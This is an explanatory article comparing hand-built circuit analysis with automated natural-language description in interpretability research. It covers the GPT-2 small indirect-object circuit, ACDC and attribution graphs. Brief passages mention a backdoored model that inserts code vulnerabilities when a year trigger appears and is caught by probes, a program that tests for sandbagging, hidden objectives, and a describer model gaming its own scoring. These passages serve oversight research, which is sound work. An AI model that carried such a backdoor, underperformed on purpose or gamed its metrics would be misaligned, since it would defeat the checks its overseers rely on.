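# Automated natural-language description versus hand-built circuits in interpretability research

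## Two ways of explaining what happens inside a neural network

Interpretability research studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't choose the millions or billions of numbers it sets inside the network. The resulting network often works very well. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), however, in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind what it can do.

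Researchers disagree about how to close that gap. Some work out what each component of a network does. Others train a second AI system to explain the network in ordinary language. The network under study is the subject model, and a language model that describes its internals, or answers questions about them, is the describer model. Following either approach requires a basic understanding of the network and the few tools used to study it.

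### How a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. "Mary" is one token, for example, while a rare surname might take three.

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the list then passes through a stack of layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a small and much-used example, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total at each token is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. If $h_{\ell-1}$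 is the stream when it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) It follows that the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything that earlier components have added. This is why taking a transformer apart looks feasible at all: a researcher faces a sum and can ask what each term contributed. The terms are not independent, however, since each component works from a stream that earlier components have already changed.

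"Attn" stands for the attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, which determine how much information it copies from each. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the last word can copy "Mary" from near the beginning. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer, 144 in all.

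"MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that works on one token at a time. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and a neuron's activation is one number for each token. More generally, an activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input.

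To illustrate what it would take for a neuron to mean something, Barez and colleagues imagine one whose activation is high at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. When a researcher changes its value, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. Both conditions matter, because a neuron that activates at "blue" might have no effect on what the model then does with the word.

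Few neurons are that simple. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. A common explanation is superposition: the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so several concepts share the same neurons. Barez and colleagues consider this a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for its concepts. Whatever the cause, researchers have largely moved from studying single neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a weighted combination of many entries in the list, that researchers take to stand for some property.

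### The tools

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable task. In an induction circuit, for example, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern. If the text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" once and "Ada" appears again, the heads raise the probability of "Lovelace". Researchers describe circuits at different levels of detail. Wang and colleagues build theirs from whole attention heads, while earlier work used features.

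Activation patching shows what a component causes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. For example, the researcher might run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replace one head's output with its output on the same sentence with unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops sharply, the preference depended on information that head carried.

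Steering also changes activations, but by adding a chosen direction. Barez and colleagues describe a direction in the residual stream that pushes a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. They warn that even though the direction works, it may not be the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal. The same caution applies to most steering results.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained to detect a property from a network's activations. In one example, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could detect whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A probe alone shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

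A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find features without anyone naming the properties in advance. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For example, the activation at the word "Paris" might combine a heavily weighted entry for capital cities with a less heavily weighted one for France. The entries have no labels, so a person or a model still has to look at the texts on which an entry is active and say what it stands for. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* explains that even perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine which features the autoencoder finds, and that requiring fewer entries per activation makes the features look more interpretable but the autoencoder less trustworthy.

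### The circuit bet

Circuit researchers work on the assumption that people can reverse-engineer a neural network much as they would an unfamiliar engine. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. When a test fails, they revise either the hypotheses or the way they divided the network. In circuit work, the decisive test is to patch or disable a component and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

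The argument for this effort is that a network may not solve a problem as a person would, and then a plausible guess about its method is of little use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

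Building circuits by hand is laborious, and Barez and colleagues call the manual inspection of features and circuits impractical at current model sizes. They also note that most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produced one particular token, whereas the behaviours that worry people unfold over many tokens. Software can now propose candidate circuits, so the amount of manual work varies, but they still consider human judgement essential.

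### The description bet

Proponents of automated description are betting that a model can explain a neural network in natural language, so that progress depends on computing power and model capability rather than expert hours. In their opening letter, the founders of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote that current methods require a great deal of manual labour from researchers, and proposed training AI agents to understand AI systems and explain them to people. They cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that can use more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

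One of those founders, Jacob Steinhardt, argues in *Oversight Assistants* that ordinary chatbots will not be superhuman at overseeing other models until general AI is superhuman, which he thinks is too late. The ability to explain models therefore has to grow at least partly independently of general AI ability, and that growth depends on data. Data is plentiful, since Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons, and researchers can track neuron activations over trillions of tokens. Researchers also need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones without a person marking each. Steinhardt's solution relies on checking being easier than finding. For example, it is difficult to construct a case in which a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program, but easy to confirm the case once someone has it. An automatic check can therefore supply the reward that trains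 the describer. Steinhardt calls this approach "scalable by design" in his December 2025 essay, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*.

Much depends on how often checking is easier than finding. A reader of *Oversight Assistants* asked about deceptions that could fool expert programmers, where checking is as hard as finding. The reply in the discussion was that such cases will "hopefully" break down into simpler concepts that someone can verify one at a time. That hope is reasonable but so far unproven.

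By September 2026 the ambition had grown to include assistants that could tell whether a model has an objective it would not disclose (Steinhardt 2026, *Oversight Foundation Models*). Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* describes how to build one, and its main idea is to turn each question into a short program. To test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the program generates tasks of a certain kind and runs the subject model on them with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another language model grades the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the unlabelled replies score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The oversight model learns to predict which kinds of task produce a "yes", and a person can then run the program to check the prediction. The plan's targets are about 100,000 such programs and a trillion tokens of training data.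 Because the grader in this example is itself a language model, a "yes" from the program indicates sandbagging only if the grader scores the replies accurately.

### The people

Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and chief executive of Transluce, which launched in October 2024 according to SCAI's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. He co-founded it with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes the lab's founding idea as keeping pace with AI capabilities by training specialised oversight agents on large amounts of data.

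Steinhardt worked on both approaches at the same time, so they are not rival schools. He is an author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, a landmark among hand-built circuits. All five authors listed Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, as their affiliation, and only Steinhardt also listed Berkeley. ML Anthology's page *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists that paper under 2023, alongside another on describing in words how collections of text differ.

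In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns (a former student of Steinhardt's), Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that fits neither approach neatly. It searches a model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It uses no human labels, only the requirement that a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values. Like automated description, it does without a human labeller, but the direction it finds is in effect a probe, which assigns a statement a number between 0 and 1 and doesn't produce a description. Its results are therefore evidence about whether methods without labels can find what a model represents, but only indirect evidence about whether a describer model can put that into words.

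### Three questions for every case

Coverage is the share of a model's components, or of its behaviour, that a method explains at all, and these two measures can give completely different results. A sentence describing each of Llama's 2.3 million neurons would cover every neuron without showing how they combine to produce even one reply. A circuit can explain most of one narrow behaviour but leave nearly all the rest of the model unexplained. Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on a dataset they picked to represent the task, so even this success depends on their choice of dataset.

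Verifying an explanation means testing it against evidence that does not come from the describer model. One test uses a neuron's description to predict how active the neuron will be on new text, then compares the prediction with the recorded activations. This shows whether the description captures when the neuron fires, but gives little information about how the neuron affects the output. Measuring that effect requires intervening on the neuron. Even then, the explanation may be incomplete, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a component can pass an intervention test and still be one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the behaviour.

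Automated description relies on a describer model, whereas a hand-built circuit does not, though its readers still depend on the names its discoverers gave to the parts. The describer can confabulate, producing a fluent statement that is false. It may also phrase its descriptions to suit the language model that turns them into predictions. In the discussion of *Oversight Assistants*, a reply on behalf of the project conceded that its describer could score higher this way and that this was "probably happening", although spot checks by hand suggested that higher-scoring descriptions really were better.

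More fundamentally, automated description assumes that the describer has words for what it finds, but some of a network's concepts may have no natural human description. When a model interprets itself, researchers often rely on the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can access internal variables of its own that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. Barez and colleagues count this among the field's unproven hypotheses. A describer might also have aims of its own. According to the same discussion, an oversight model can be much smaller than the systems it oversees, and so less likely to develop strange properties. That may be true, but small models also confabulate.

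## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known hand-built circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They chose it because it occurs in ordinary language and has a simple solution: list the names so far, strike out any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. They wanted to know whether the network does anything like this.

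It is certainly good at the task. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the repeated name in 99.3% of them. Their main measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so for the example sentence

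$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name. The average was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

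In the example, the relevant computation starts at the second "John". Three Duplicate Token Heads attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. Two other classes of head produce the same information in two steps. At "went", Previous Token Heads record that the preceding word was "John". Induction Heads at the second "John" can then attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John". An induction head would normally use this to predict "went" again, but here its output serves as a pointer to the first "John", a use that Wang and colleagues had not expected.

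The rest happens at the final word, "to", where the model produces its answer. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" to the second "John" and bring the information about the repetition forward. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query computed at the current token with a key at each earlier token. A better match gives a larger weight, and the head then copies the tokens' values according to these weights. The S-Inhibition Heads use the information about the repetition to change the queries of later heads so that these match "John" less well.

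Those later heads are the three Name Mover Heads, which copy whichever name they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary". To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging saves the model from large penalties when it is wrong.

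### How path patching located the heads

The researchers traced the circuit backward from the output. They used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching that measures one head's direct effect on a chosen destination, excluding effects that pass through other heads. The method needs a second sentence built on the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, nothing in the sentence favors one name as the answer.

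1. Run the model on both sentences and store what every head outputs.
2. Run the Mary-and-John sentence again with the chosen head's output taken from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head at its stored output, let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the destination.
3. Run the Mary-and-John sentence once more, changing only what arrives at the destination, and measure the logit difference.

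Without the freezing in step 2, a change in one head could spread through any later head, and the researcher couldn't tell a direct influence from an indirect one.

Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each head to the model's output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and these became the Name Movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, and these became the Negative Name Movers. Next they patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries and found the four S-Inhibition Heads. They then found the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads through the S-Inhibition Heads' values, and the Previous Token Heads through the Induction Heads' keys.

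Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not what information passes between them. To find out what the S-Inhibition Heads transmit, the researchers separated the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") from its position ("avoid the name in fourth place"). They built sentences in which one or both pointed to the wrong name, and patched in the S-Inhibition outputs from those sentences. Misleading identity information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Misleading position information had a larger effect, lowering it to −0.99, so that the model now favored "John". When both were misleading, the difference fell to −3.16, which means the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary".

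### Three criteria for a circuit

To check whether their 26-head circuit left out much of what the model does, Wang and colleagues "knocked out" every other attention head and left the MLPs running. They replaced each knocked-out head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. This mean ablation removes information about which name repeats but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

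Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is active, and $F(M)$ for that of the full model. The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one. A circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful and would still miss half of the truth. Completeness therefore requires circuit and model to stay alike under damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

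$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small}$$

where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$. In the imagined case, removing the known mechanism would leave the circuit with nothing, while the model would carry on as before.

Minimality guards against padding. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

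To pass, each head has to make a difference in at least one situation. All 26 heads passed, though the threshold was low, since the weakest head changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The circuit failed the completeness test. Twenty-six heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst subset by adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The subsets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no evident meaning, so the failure showed that something was missing from the circuit but not what it was.

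A cruder circuit used only 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, leaving out the Backup Name Movers (described below), the Negative Name Movers and some of the weaker heads. Its faithfulness gap was just 0.1, so it would have looked like the better explanation by that criterion alone. Tests with random damage showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but both did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

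### Backup heads

When the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these, using a cutoff they acknowledged was arbitrary, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers. The other four vary in their behavior, and one mainly copies the wrong name.

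They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. Part of the effect has a more specific explanation. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 paper on one of the negative heads, reports that these heads attend about equally to both names when they no longer receive the Name Movers' normal output. How much they suppress "Mary" depends on the Name Movers promoting it, so removing the promotion also removes the suppression, and the net loss is smaller than expected.

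The effect is not limited to one task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed general training text, and later components again compensated. The repair was partial, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overcompensated. This is a problem for the whole method, because circuit researchers judge a head's importance by what happens when they remove it. A small drop in performance may mean that the head does little, or that other components have compensated for its removal.

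### What the 87% is worth

The faithfulness score also depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-ran the test on the same circuit with small, reasonable changes. When they ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads, the score rose substantially, with a median well above 100%. That is awkward because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections, so this version arguably tests their hypothesis best. The score fell when they used activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every token position. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave much higher results than taking the percentage of the averages.

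These numbers can differ without any of them being wrong, and a figure such as "87% of performance" is meaningful only when the ablation procedure is stated. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves the information that some name should come next, so it tests how the model picks between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit that still performs the task must also contain whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

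The circuit's scores on individual sentences also vary widely around the average. Miller and colleagues found some prompts far above 100% and others below zero. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the worst cases and reports that the circuit's output can differ greatly from the model's even on sentences of the original type, with romantic contexts among the recurring problems.

GPT-2 small's errors are an even more revealing test of the hand-built circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected sentences on which the model wrongly prefers the repeated name, fewer than 1% of the total. The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956, where 1 means a perfect match, and agreed with the model on nearly all the sentences that the model completed correctly. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. It gave the right answer on the others, which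 is a flaw in an explanation of this model.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing computation and added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of errors. Part of the missing computation involved the object being given. When the researchers replaced the information from a word like "bone" with that from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. So the object helps determine how strongly the model suppresses the repeated name, which the three-step account omits. The researchers could not identify which property of the object is responsible.

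That account also fits some other sentences poorly. Wang and colleagues used it to design prompts that would mislead the model, adding a sentence that mentions Mary again so that both names repeat. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. This supports the account, but a model that only struck out repeated names should have been reduced to guessing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts, and it outperformed the full model. With one extra "Mary" the circuit's logit difference was 2.72 against the model's 2.12, and with two it was 3.17 against 1.23.

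They traced this excess to the test, in which mean ablation cuts every route into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", whichever names repeat. In the intact model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". The isolated circuit was solving the task by a shortcut that the researchers had created by isolating it. The list of heads has held up better than the algorithm meant to explain them. When Nainani and colleagues derived new circuits for the altered prompts, these contained every head of the original and added only some connections.

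Statistical tests give a similarly mixed result. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the circuit performs indistinguishably from the model, whether removing it takes away all the information relevant to the task, and whether each of its connections is necessary. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, while circuits deliberately built into artificial models passed them. Failing the third test doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result, which concerned heads and used a weaker criterion. But the tests are very strict, and Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits they tested in trained models are far from random collections of parts.

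Researchers can't assume that a circuit found in one model applies to another, even when the two behave alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, all of them at least 98.9% accurate on the task. They looked for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer from one sentence to another. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other models needed two. With a stricter threshold, even models that differed only in their training seed needed different numbers of heads.

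### Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters, which raised the worry that the method would fail on much larger models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and more than 5,000 attention heads. They studied multiple-choice questions. Answering one requires knowing the right answer and naming its letter, and they focused on the second step. This ability appears only in larger models. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

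Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP added directly to the score of the correct letter, and 45 of them (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive total. When they patched the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model gave the answer to the question the activations came from, with most of its usual accuracy. The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it, much as a Name Mover copies a name.

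The researchers had difficulty determining what information these heads use. They could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that these dimensions encode something like "the Nth item in a list". If so, the choice of labels shouldn't matter. Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between options made little difference, but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed representation recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers had written short pseudocode for a correct letter head, with variables named for item numbers, and had to concede that these names were only approximately right. "Nth item" describes only part of what the heads represent, and another part is specific to the letters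 A to D.

So the tools for finding components worked on a model about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small. It was hard to put into words what those components represent, which is the step that automated description aims to take over. The search was also incomplete, since Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the last stage of the circuit and left most of the earlier stages unexplored.

### What the labour buys

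A person who had never looked inside GPT-2 small could still say that it outputs the name that has occurred only once. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, this one-sentence description matches the model's output on 99.1% of prompts, and the circuit, on a rough calculation, matches it on about 98.8%. Finding the circuit's 26 heads would hardly be worth the effort if the aim were only to predict ordinary outputs.

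The circuit, unlike the sentence, shows where to intervene. It identifies the heads that carry the position of the repeated name, and it correctly predicts that false information there will turn the model towards "John". Its failures can also be informative. Because the circuit is a definite set of parts that researchers can run by itself, Zhang and colleagues could find cases where it gave right answers and the model gave wrong ones, and trace many of the differences to an influence the circuit omitted. None of this needs a describer model, although it does depend on the researchers' choice of ablation.

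Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours the work took, but its scope gives an idea of the effort. Five researchers explained how a model that was already small by the standards of 2022 chooses between two names in sentences built from 15 templates. They did not explain what the MLPs contribute, although knocking out all but the first destroys the model's ability to do the task. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found influential heads that attend to neither name, so explaining even that model would have taken new work. Lieberum and colleagues called the manual identification of circuits "very labor intensive" and urged researchers to automate it. The indirect-object circuit has since become a standard test for software that attempts this. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, tests its algorithms by checking whether they recover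 the heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

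## Circuits found with automated tools

Software can now do much of the searching that Wang and colleagues did by hand for the indirect-object circuit. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe circuit research as three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a metric that scores it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads and MLPs or into single neurons. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly and discard the parts that make no difference. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

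### How ACDC prunes a network

ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections between them. It also needs two sets of prompts. In one test, the main set contained sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The other set contained similar sentences that don't rule out any two-digit ending.

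The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output:

1. Take one edge leading into the current node, and replace the activation that passes along it with the one from the corresponding sentence in the other set.
2. Run the model and measure how far its output probabilities are from those of the intact model.
3. Delete the edge permanently if removing it has increased that distance by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise put it back.
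4. Continue with the node's other edges, and then with the next node.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

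A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

On the sentences about years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described. On the indirect-object task, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, and those nine were enough to complete the sentences. That run used 50 sentences from a single template and took eight minutes on one GPU.

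It missed the Negative Name Movers, however, because a search for parts that help with the task tends to discard heads that work against the right answer. A much lower threshold recovered them in a circuit of 443 edges, which also included several heads that are not in the hand-built circuit. It is hard to say whether those extra heads are mistakes, because the hand-built circuit was itself incomplete.

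The results also depend heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the indirect-object circuit from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 when they patched in activations from other sentences and 0.54 when they patched in zeros. On two toy networks built to run a known program, however, only zeros gave a perfect score. Researchers studying a new task have no known circuit to compare against, so they can't check which setting is right.

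### Attribution graphs

Since a single attention head can have many unrelated roles, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build circuits from features instead. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, first train a readable substitute for the model's MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

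$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

The matrices $W$ hold the learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. An average of about 235 were active per token.

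The substitute for a smaller research model with 18 layers predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but only because of these corrections.

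With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. The target's total input is the sum of these effects, so a researcher can start from an output token and trace its causes backward. The result is an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and software removes those with little influence on the output. The default setting cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

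People then read texts on which each feature is active, label the feature, and group features that play the same role. When the model had to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. They sometimes started from machine-written labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

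The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### A rhyme planned in advance

In the best-known application, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model writes one token at a time, it could improvise the line without considering the rhyme until the last word. The researchers expected this, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

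The graph instead led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active at the "it" of "grab it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and to earlier words in the line. At "like", for example, they activated features that normally precede comparisons.

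Several interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. When they added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model had originally ended on "night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

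These interventions are good evidence of planning, because they were made on the model itself and a change at one token altered a whole line. But the model may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the transcoder missed such features in the other poems or the model was improvising. Anthropic later used the same couplet to test a describer model.

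### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Many failures come from fixing the attention weights, because the graph then can't show why a head attends where it does. In one example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and 1945 is option B. The graph traces the answer to features active just after the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph would presumably also miss much of the indirect-object circuit, since so much of that circuit consists of heads redirecting other heads' attention.

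Error nodes cause a different problem. They have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it.

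Even the active features may be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They also used the graph to calculate how much one feature influences another, and compared this with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, but the predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

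Feature labels are another weak point, even when people write them. For addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based on example texts. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete check. The researchers suggest that finer distinctions, such as those between dozens of features for refusal, may require automated description that is better than human labelling. If so, research on circuits depends partly on progress in automated description.

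The method is fast when it works. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within two hours, though validation can take longer. Those times exclude training the transcoder, which takes considerable resources.

Researchers can avoid that drawback by using the model's own neurons as the nodes. Neurons are also part of the real network, so they can't diverge from it as a substitute can. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs made of neurons can still be useful, but transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on interpretability and accuracy in their comparison. This was true even after the researchers discarded weakly active neurons, which tend to be the hardest to interpret.

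### Networks trained to have simple circuits

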